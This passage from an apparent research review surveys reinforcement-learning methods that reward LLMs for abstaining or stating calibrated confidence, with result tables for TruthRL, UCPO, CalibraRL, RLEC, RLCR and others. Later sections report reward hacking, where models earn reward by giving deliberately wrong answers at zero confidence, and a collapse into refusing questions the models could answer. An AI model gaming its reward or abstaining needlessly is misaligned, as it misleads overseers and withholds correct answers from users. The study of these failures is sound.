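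The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and had a language model check the answers against the key. The models worked either from memory or with retrieval, which means that the prompt included documents found by a search. These are the results for Llama on CRAG's test questions:

| Setting | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
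| From memory | Two-level reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| From memory | TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| With retrieval | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| With retrieval | Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| With retrieval | TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the untrained model, TruthRL cut errors by 28 points on answers from memory but added no correct answers, so the errors became abstentions. With retrieval, correct answers rose by almost eight points. The two-level reward raised them even more, so the gain probably came from learning to use the documents, not from the reward for abstaining. Compared with the two-level reward, TruthRL lowered correct answers by about four points in each setting, but it lowered errors by 41 points from memory and 20 with retrieval, which is a very good trade at $\lambda=1$.

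TruthRL lost more correct answers on harder questions from other datasets. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, Llama with retrieval got 26.1% right after two-level training and 15.0% after TruthRL, a drop of more than two fifths. The TruthRL score was still higher than the untrained model's 12.5%. Errors fell from 73.7% with two-level training to 15.9% with TruthRL.

In one test, the errors did mostly become correct answers. On questions with two possible answers, such as which of two things is larger, the share of correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9% and errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. Wei and colleagues give no figures for the two-level reward on these questions, so the cause could again be practice at the task.

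Training a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, with TruthRL had the more usual result of fewer errors but almost no change in correct answers. Averaged over four datasets, errors fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while correct answers went from 50.7% to 50.9%. GPT-5 got more of the same questions wrong (28.3%) but also more right (65.1%).

Raising the reward for abstaining made the models abstain more often, as the threshold rule predicts. The team tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which put the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG with retrieval, the models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, respectively. Going from 0 to +0.5 reduced errors by 3.6 percentage points and correct answers by 6.1 percentage points.

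A more elaborate reward did worse. Before training, the team sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if all were wrong, it rewarded abstention as highly as a correct answer. Errors on CRAG rose from 19.4% to 21.9%, and correct answers fell by two percentage points. The team attributes this to labels that described the model before training and became outdated as it learned, the same weakness that affected earlier training on knowledge feedback.

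The quality of the answer checker mattered far more. When strict text matching replaced the language model as the checker, the trained policy abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. Rejecting correct answers because of their wording lowers the expected reward for answering, so the policy learns to abstain.

The study also compared TruthRL with an RLHF baseline, which few studies do. Without retrieval, RLHF raised Llama's average error rate over the four datasets from 53.1% to 57.8% and lowered its rate of correct answers from 32.1% to 20.7%. With retrieval, RLHF reduced the error rate slightly, from 54.1% to 49.6%. TruthRL's average error rates were 20.5% without retrieval and 18.8% with it.

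### Fixed rewards on easy and hard questions

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *UCPO* that a fixed reward for abstaining works only in a narrow range of difficulty. They set the reward at 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a right one and $r_u$ for an abstention. TruthRL's rewards are equivalent to setting $r_u=0.5$, because GRPO's normalisation removes the difference in scale.

If $P_r$ and $P_w$ are the shares of right and wrong answers in a group, an abstention has a negative advantage when

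$$P_r>\frac{r_u}{1-r_u}\,P_w$$

With $r_u=0.5$, this happens as soon as right answers outnumber wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues describe it as a bias that suppresses honest doubt in capable models. But it also follows from the threshold rule, because a model that gets a question right more than half the time should answer it when $\lambda=1$. A developer who wants more caution could raise the penalty.

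A more serious objection is that when a model gets most training questions wrong, abstaining is the easiest way to gain reward, and the model can abstain more and more until it stops attempting answers. With $r_u$ at 0.5 or above, Llama 3.1 8B came to abstain on nearly all the competition mathematics problems it was trained on.

UCPO makes the incentive depend on how often the model already abstains. It first computes the advantages of right and wrong answers by comparing them only with each other. An abstention then gets the right answers' advantage multiplied by

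$$\gamma=\frac{P_w}{P_u+P_w}(1-P_u)-\frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}P_u$$

where $P_u$ is the share of abstentions. The first term encourages abstention while errors are common and abstentions rare. The second discourages it once the model abstains often on questions that it can answer. In the earlier group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, $\gamma$ is 0.42 and the abstentions' advantage is +0.59. With one right answer, one wrong one and six abstentions, it is −0.34, so the update pushes the model back towards answering. The reward in TruthRL would leave those six abstentions at zero. In practice, the team also averaged $\gamma$ with its mean over the batch and stretched its range, because eight samples give a noisy estimate.

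The paper reports precision and an F-score, which are enough to calculate the three rates. The table shows these rates for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, a set of math problems, and MMLU-Redux2, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. "Ordinary GRPO" rewards only correct answers.

| Test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Ordinary GRPO | 43.9% | 56.0% | 0.0% |
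| MATH500 | Fixed reward of 0.5 | 16.4% | 12.1% | 71.5% |
| MATH500 | UCPO | 45.3% | 29.0% | 25.7% |
| MMLU-Redux2 | Ordinary GRPO | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0.0% |
| MMLU-Redux2 | Fixed reward of 0.5 | 65.4% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| MMLU-Redux2 | UCPO | 60.1% | 14.0% | 26.0% |

On MATH500, UCPO halved the errors without losing correct answers, while the fixed reward lost well over half of the correct answers. This strongly supports the claim about hard tasks. The result on general knowledge is less favourable. Compared with the fixed reward, UCPO removed another 3.5 points of errors but lost 5.3 points of correct answers. With Qwen3-8B on the same test, it removed 5.0 points of errors relative to ordinary GRPO but lost 6.8 points of correct answers, which is a bad trade at $\lambda=1$.

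Zeng and colleagues suggest that many of the lost answers were lucky guesses, since a multiple-choice test rewards guessing. They checked this by testing ordinary GRPO on the questions that UCPO had declined. It got 37% right on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, and 55% on MMLU-Redux2. These questions were clearly harder than the rest, but 55% is well above the 25% expected from random choice among four options, so random guessing does not explain many of the correct answers.

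UCPO also discards every group without at least one right and one wrong answer, which is a weakness for reducing hallucination. If the policy guesses the county judge's birthday eight times and is always wrong, UCPO drops the question from the update. The policy can then learn to abstain on such questions only from other questions that it sometimes gets right.

The learned abstention seems to generalise to some extent. On five multiple-choice sets that mix answerable questions with ones missing necessary information, UCPO abstained on 60.5% of the questions where it should have, compared with 39.9% for the fixed reward and none for ordinary GRPO. But about a third of UCPO's abstentions were on questions it should have answered.

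### Needless abstention with retrieved documents

A model may abstain on a question that it would usually get right. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled further answers to questions on which LLaMA3-8B had abstained. Accuracy was often low, but it was above 50% for some questions and close to 100% for a few.

CalibraRL therefore sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. Of the 32 responses it samples, it counts the right and wrong answers and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability $h$ that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50%. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. An abstention earns

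$$0.5\,(2h-1)$$

If the model gives two right and eight wrong answers, $h$ is 0.97 and the reward for abstaining is +0.47. With eight right and two wrong, the reward is −0.47. A single wrong answer gives $h=0.75$ and a reward of only +0.25, because one answer is weak evidence. The break-even point stays near 50%, as in TruthRL, but the incentive on either side of it is stronger. CalibraRL also penalises wrong answers more if the model assigned them a high probability.

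All the models compared received the same five Wikipedia passages for each question. The table shows averages over three question sets, calculated from the paper's measures.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Correct answers only | 53.8% | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |
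| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answers only | 55.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

For LLaMA3-8B, CalibraRL's error rate was six points lower than TruthRL's, but its rate of correct answers was also six points lower, so there was no net gain at $\lambda=1$. For Qwen, CalibraRL's error rate was 3.7 points lower and its rate of correct answers was 1.7 points higher.

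The new abstention reward probably did not fix needless abstention. When Zhang and colleagues ran CalibraRL with this reward fixed at zero, LLaMA3-8B abstained less (46.2%) and got more right (37.7%), and Qwen showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The adaptive reward made both models more cautious, reducing errors slightly more than it reduced correct answers. As the first and third rows for each model show, a model trained only for correct answers got 15 to 18 percentage points more right than CalibraRL, but gave false answers to nearly half of all questions.

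### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed penalty trains the model to accept the same risk of error for every user, although errors harm some users more than others. If the user states a target $p$ in the prompt, training can set the penalty to $\lambda=p/(1-p)$, which makes the threshold for answering exactly $p$. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

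An earlier attempt at this, Explicit Risk Thresholding, produced a model that behaved the same at every confidence target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group of two abstentions and six wrong answers, the rewards are 0 and −1 at a target of 50%, and 0 and −9 at 90%. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

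Their method, RLEC, subtracts the mean but skips the division. The advantages in the example are then +0.75 and −0.25 at a target of 50%, and +6.75 and −2.25 at 90%. Questions with high targets now dominate the updates, which makes training unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards for a question by $(1-p)^b$. This doesn't move the threshold, because the factor is positive and the same for every reward. During training, $b$ rises from 0 to 1, so the penalties are at full strength early on, when the model has to learn to distinguish the targets, and smaller later.

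The team trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and on questions about supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Per 100 questions, that is roughly 55 right and 26 wrong answers at the low target, and 41 right and 10 wrong at the high one. The higher target therefore prevented 16 errors but lost 14 correct answers. A user who considers an error nine times as bad as a correct answer is good would gladly accept this, but the accuracy still fell short of the 90% target.

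The tradeoff was better on competition mathematics, where raising a low target filtered out many wrong answers but barely changed the share of right ones. Training also did not reduce accuracy when the user required an answer to every question. The 30-billion-parameter model then got 52.4% right on average, compared with 52.3% after ordinary training.

RLEC did worst on obscure factual questions, the kind that matter most for hallucination. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of such questions, the larger model could answer only 8.3%. Across targets from 0 to 90%, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short of the target by 36.8 points on average, about the shortfall expected if 9% of its answers were right at every target. The model still scored higher on this test than it did with ordinary training, presumably because it answered fewer questions, but it was hardly any better at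 picking out the ones it knew. On AA-Omniscience the average shortfall was 20.9 points. He and colleagues suggest that mistakes on such tests reflect missing knowledge, which limits how much a confidence target can help.

### How a model can stop answering

When every response in a group is an abstention, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can drive a model into this state and leave it there, even on questions it could answer.

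They describe the choice between answering and abstaining by a single number $v$, the log-odds of answering, so that the model answers with probability $P=\sigma(v)$. The reference policy's value is $v_0$. The training signal for $v$ is

$$P(1-P)\,\Big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta\,(v-v_0)\Big]$$

The first part in the brackets is the expected score for answering, and the last is the KL penalty's pull towards the reference policy. Both are multiplied by $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. As the model stops answering, the reward that could correct it and the KL penalty that should keep it close to the reference policy therefore both have less effect.

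This alone doesn't explain why a model would stop answering questions it would probably get right. Suppose $\lambda=3$, and the model is 90% likely to be right on half the training questions and 20% likely on the rest. Answering earns +0.6 on the first half and −2.2 on the second, or −0.8 on average. If the model could adjust its behaviour on each question separately, it would learn to answer the first half and decline the second. But a network shares its parameters across questions, so the large losses on the hard ones can make it less likely to answer any of them. As the model declines more often, the mean reward rises from −0.8 towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress to the developer.

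The KL penalty is also too small to outweigh the benefit of always abstaining. If the reference policy answers 88% of the time, always abstaining gives a KL divergence of only about 2.1, which is a penalty of 0.02 points with beta at 0.01. In the example, it avoids a loss of about 0.7 points. A KL divergence in the opposite direction would prevent this collapse because it grows without limit as the policy approaches total abstention, but RLHF doesn't use it.

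GRPO also distorts the penalty for wrong answers. When the model abstains so often that a group of eight responses contains at most one answer, a wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The actual confidence threshold for answering becomes 50%, whatever the developer intended. The same loss of information caused the earlier work on user-set targets to fail. Discarding groups in which every response is an abstention and sampling new ones does not help, because the expected signal per sampled response stays the same.

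Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models, using factual questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first word had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. They used a training algorithm without GRPO's division to rule out GRPO's distortion as the cause. On 500 held-out questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so nearly all the refusals replaced correct answers. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result.

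A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It remained collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, although its average probability of answering these questions reached only 0.65. Because this was a single run, it doesn't show how often models recover.

The proposed fix removes abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a numerical confidence, so every sample contains an answer to learn from. It earns one reward for a correct answer and another for accurate confidence. After training, a separate rule withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. The share of questions the smaller model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model answered 98% of questions, and its accuracy reached 94%. A simple classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, and confidence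 stated in words has not been tested.

One explanation for TruthRL's success is that its penalty is 1, which GRPO's distortion leaves unchanged. Another is that answering every question in its training data probably didn't lose points. The second explanation is only partly convincing, because without retrieval both of TruthRL's starting models gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG's test questions, and neither collapsed. It is supported by the UCPO experiments, where Llama collapsed on competition mathematics problems that it mostly got wrong, under a reward equivalent to TruthRL's. A negative average score seems to make collapse possible but not certain. Developers can watch for collapse by tracking how often the model answers questions it is known to get right, since the problem won't show in the reward curve alone.

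### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used a prompt and no training. They told the model that a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%. They also asked the model to state its confidence and gave it five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model abstained, they asked for its best guess so they could count the correct answers it had withheld.

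The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects. The rates are calculated from the paper's figures. The confidence threshold in the third row withholds the answers with the lowest stated confidence, and the researchers set it so that the model answered as many questions as it did with I-CALM.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
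| Question only | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| Confidence threshold | 38% | 18% | 44% |
| I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% |

I-CALM withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. It did not turn any wrong answers into correct ones, since the prompt adds no knowledge. The plain confidence threshold did slightly better for this model, but I-CALM did better on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and on Llama 3 8B, which abstained on almost every question when it was simply allowed to say "I don't know".

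These results are similar in size to those from training, although the models and questions differ too much for a direct comparison. The prompt works on models available only through a company's interface, and it needs no answer key.

Stating the scoring in the prompt made GPT-5 mini more cautious, but it still answered too often. Its answers under I-CALM were right 64.5% of the time, and answering scores better than abstaining only above 70%. It scored 0.34 points per question on the prompt's scale, while abstaining from every question would have scored 0.40. Kalai and colleagues found the same problem when they stated penalties to four larger models.

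## Does rewarding accurate confidence reduce false answers?

Rewarding accurate confidence makes a model's stated confidence much more reliable, but on its own it hardly changes how many false answers the model gives. False answers fall when a person or program acts on that confidence, for instance by withholding doubtful answers or choosing between several attempts. The most successful methods need known correct answers during training, and those that rely on preferences alone have had weaker results.

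### How much uncertainty information survives RLHF

Confidence can help catch errors only if it tends to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

An early study, *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), compared Llama 2 models before and after RLHF. The tuned models gave less varied answers and were more confident, but semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, still separated right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.78 before RLHF and 0.85 after.

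Withholding the most uncertain 5% of a tuned model's answers raised the accuracy of the rest from 84.4% to 86.0%, and withholding 25% raised it to 92.6%. The paper's claim that abstention improves correctness by 2% to 8% comes from these gains. Per 100 questions, withholding 25% prevented about 10 false answers but also withheld about 15 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false answer does more harm than a correct answer does good.

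Newer measurements are less encouraging. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while models with further training were often overconfident. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than the version further trained with DPO, which trains directly on preferences.

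Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% probability across a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would lower the loss, so pretraining tends to correct the overconfidence. Preference training lacks this correction because it makes higher-scoring answers more likely whether or not the extra probability is warranted. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics, even in pretrained models, which became underconfident.

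A model may also answer so consistently that repeated sampling gives no sign of its uncertainty. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested an aligned model on 790 TruthfulQA questions, sampling ten answers to each. All ten answers had the same meaning on 40% of the questions when judged by word overlap, and on 79% when judged by embeddings. On the questions where all ten matched by word overlap, agreement between samples had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance, while token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.60.

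The size of the effect depends on the model and its training. In a separate comparison, the share of questions with ten matching answers was 1.0% for the pretrained Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for its tuned version. The share was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5% for Tulu 3, an open model trained with DPO and verifiable rewards.

When sampled answers vary, they can contain information that the model's stated confidence leaves out. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on SimpleQA. The AUROC was 0.56 for the model's stated confidence and 0.83 for agreement between 16 sampled answers. Even agreement did not behave like a proper probability, because on 31% of two-step questions it gave higher confidence for the whole question than for the second step with the first already solved, although the whole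 question cannot be easier. Confidence rewards are meant to train the model to include more of the information from its samples in the confidence it states.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a number to a stated confidence once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, is proper, and one can turn it into a reward by subtracting it from a point for being right:

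$$R = a-(q-a)^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated confidence, and $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big]-(1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq-q^2 \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term penalizes misstating the probability and is zero only when $q=p$, so the best expected reward is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

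Suppose the model's best guess at the county judge's birthday has a 20% chance of being right. Its expected reward is −0.45 if it states 90% confidence and 0.04, the maximum for this answer, if it states 20%. A model that states 20% confidence on every question like this is perfectly calibrated but still wrong four times in five. If the answer checker marks "I don't know" as wrong, abstaining with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does slightly better on average by guessing and stating 20% confidence.

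Accurate confidence reduces the number of false answers that reach the user only if the system treats low-confidence answers differently. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 40 questions at 90% confidence and 60 at 20%, it gives 48 correct answers and 52 false ones. A program that withholds every answer below 50% confidence leaves 36 correct and 4 false. Calibration also has to come with a good AUROC to be useful. A model that attached 48% confidence to all 100 answers would be equally well calibrated, but its AUROC would be only 0.5, and the same program would withhold everything.

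### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and called the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, answers, analyses its own uncertainty, and then states a confidence. The team applied GRPO without a KL penalty to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B.

The main training set was 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, the team removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The comparison model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Another baseline added a second language model trained to predict whether the first was right. The last two columns are averages over six tasks not used in training.

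| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | New-task accuracy | New-task calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, but the model still got 37.9% of the questions wrong, compared with 37.0% after ordinary training. On the new tasks, its error rate was 2.3 points lower. The calibration carried over only partly, since an average calibration error of 0.21 is still large. An AUROC of 0.69 is also modest, so a confidence threshold would withhold many correct answers along with the false ones.

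Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar result. Calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.26 with the correctness reward to 0.10 with RLCR, while accuracy stayed at about 73%. When the team first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis, calibration improved further, but accuracy on other tasks dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The reward contributed more to calibration than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR at test time raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened the responses by more than half.

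The confidence figures can also improve the answers. Suppose three of five attempts give the date 1809, with confidences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the other two give 1812, with 0.7 and 0.8. A majority vote picks 1809, but a vote weighted by confidence picks 1812. Damani and colleagues found that weighted voting was more accurate than majority voting on average across seven datasets. Weighted voting corrects some false answers instead of just flagging them, but it requires generating several answers to each question.

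### Rewarding Doubt

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that trains only the confidence, not the answers. It uses the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives a model with stated confidence $q$ a reward of $\log q$ for a correct answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is highest where $p/q=(1-p)/(1-q)$, which again means $q=p$. This rule punishes extreme overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score. A wrong answer at 99% confidence earns −4.6, and at 100% the penalty would be infinite, so the team capped it.

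The model first answers the question. It then treats that answer as fixed and states a confidence from 0 to 10, and PPO updates the model on the confidence alone. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA and compared it with the original model on three tests:

| Test | Calibration error before → after | AUROC before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
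| MedQA (medical) | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 50.7% → 51.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 68.6% → 71.6% |

The share of false answers on TriviaQA did not change, by design. AUROC improved substantially, and the improvement extended to medical questions and, to a lesser extent, to commonsense ones. The model at first assigned high confidence to nearly everything but came to use the full range, so a confidence threshold would now catch many of its errors.

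Two alternatives that need less training did almost as well on TriviaQA. A classifier that read the model's internal activations had a slightly lower calibration error (0.019) and an AUROC of 0.82. Measuring agreement between repeated answers, which requires no training, also gave an AUROC of 0.82. But the classifier transferred poorly to the other tests, and repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for every answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

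### Which rewards can a model game?

Rewarding Doubt avoids a serious flaw in its reward by keeping the answers fixed. If the model could also choose its answers, it would do best by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which gets a perfect score of 0. The Brier score has the same flaw when it is the whole reward. Adding a reward for correct answers fixes this only if that reward is large enough compared with the confidence penalty.

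Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations are safe and tested them in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The second column of the table gives the expected reward when the model states its confidence honestly. If that value is negative for some $p$, the model earns more reward by deliberately answering questions with that $p$ wrongly. The other columns show the post-training accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B Instruct on the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

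| Reward | Expected value | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $p$ | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | $p^2$ | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | $2p^2-p$ | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | $-p(1-p)$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

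The results follow the theory closely. An honest attempt is not worth making if its chance of being right is below 50% with the doubled Brier score, or below about 65% with the full logarithmic score. Models trained with these rewards lost the largest share of their accuracy on hard questions, where their chances were lowest. Training on the logarithmic score alone (not in the table) also drove accuracy to zero. When the logarithmic term had a weight of about 0.19, accuracy stayed close to the level reached with the correctness reward, though in theory this reward is safe only if training also keeps confidence from getting too close to 0 or 1.

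The model sometimes gamed the reward by replying "Unknown" with zero confidence, which is better for a user than a confident falsehood. Doubling the Brier score in effect rewards the model for abstaining when it is less than 50% likely to be right, much like the abstention rewards that other teams designed deliberately. But it gives the same reward for an invented answer labelled with zero confidence. On DeepMath, it also led the model to give up on questions it could otherwise get right about half the time, which resembles the collapse that Che and colleagues described.

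The two kinds of reward are closely related mathematically. As with user-set targets, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. Stating a confidence of 70% is equivalent to answering at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at the rest. Tan and colleagues show that averaging the scores over all thresholds gives a confidence reward that the model cannot expect to increase by misstating its confidence. RLCR's reward is this average with weight $2(1-t)$, so low thresholds count most. A developer can train one model this way and let each user choose a threshold later.

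Under RLCR's reward, overstating the probability of being correct by 20 points is penalised as much as understating it by 20. Tan and colleagues also tried rewards that penalise one kind of error more, and the trained models' confidence mostly shifted in the expected direction. The most cautious reward gives $q$ for a correct answer and $q+\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. It left accuracy nearly unchanged on three of the four datasets. On easy DeepMath problems, however, accuracy was 33.1%, so this reward can be hard to train with even though in theory it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

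### PPO-M and PPO-C

The methods described so far need known correct answers. Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, and they proposed two corrections that stay within preference-based RLHF.

PPO-M changes the reward model. The team took pairs of answers from preference data and attached a random high confidence (7 to 10) or low confidence (0 to 3) to copies of each. They then fine-tuned the reward model with the loss

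$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,\text{high})-r(y_w,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_l,\text{low})-r(y_l,\text{high})\big)$$

This trains the reward model to score high confidence higher on the answer raters chose, $y_w$, and low confidence higher on the one they rejected, $y_l$.

PPO-C leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts the score during training. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer, and compares that score $\hat r$ with a running average $m$ of recent scores:

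$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-m)(s-0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 at 90% confidence and 1.4 at 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

Neither correction is a proper scoring rule. PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so for a given score the reward is always highest at 0% or 100% confidence. An answer that scores below average can also earn the average by stating zero confidence, which weakens the incentive to improve poor answers. More important, PPO-C uses the preference score as a proxy for correctness. If a fluent but invented birthday scores above average, PPO-C rewards the policy for stating high confidence in it.

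The results show the same limits. The table gives averages over six datasets for Llama3-8B answering directly, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Both methods lowered the calibration error on every dataset, and general conversation quality stayed about the same. But accuracy and AUROC hardly changed. The models learned to state lower confidence without getting much better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, so discarding answers below a confidence threshold would remove few more errors than before.

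Bani-Harouni and colleagues later compared both methods with Rewarding Doubt on TriviaQA. PPO-M had a calibration error of 0.33 and an AUROC of 0.53, and PPO-C had 0.36 and 0.54. Rewarding Doubt, which uses an answer key in training, had 0.02 and 0.86. The comparison is not entirely even, because the models trained with PPO-M and PPO-C answered fewer questions correctly (57% and 53%, against 63% for Rewarding Doubt). Still, the gap in AUROC suggests that an answer key makes the training much more effective.

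### RLMF

Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF) aims for faithful calibration, in which a model's confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from factual calibration, in which confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model repeats the same misconception in every sample, high confidence is faithful even though the answer is false.

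The method has two stages. The model first learns by GRPO to attach a confidence to each sentence it writes, with rewards for faithfulness, correctness, factual calibration and format. It also predicts what share of its sentences carry a faithful confidence. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is this prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the actual share, the quality of the self-judgement is

$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

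When a response is more faithful than its group's average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1+Z$. A perfect prediction doubles that part, and a prediction of 30% when the true share is 80% still multiplies it by 1.75. Because the factor is usually close to 2, some of the benefit may come simply from giving faithfulness more weight.

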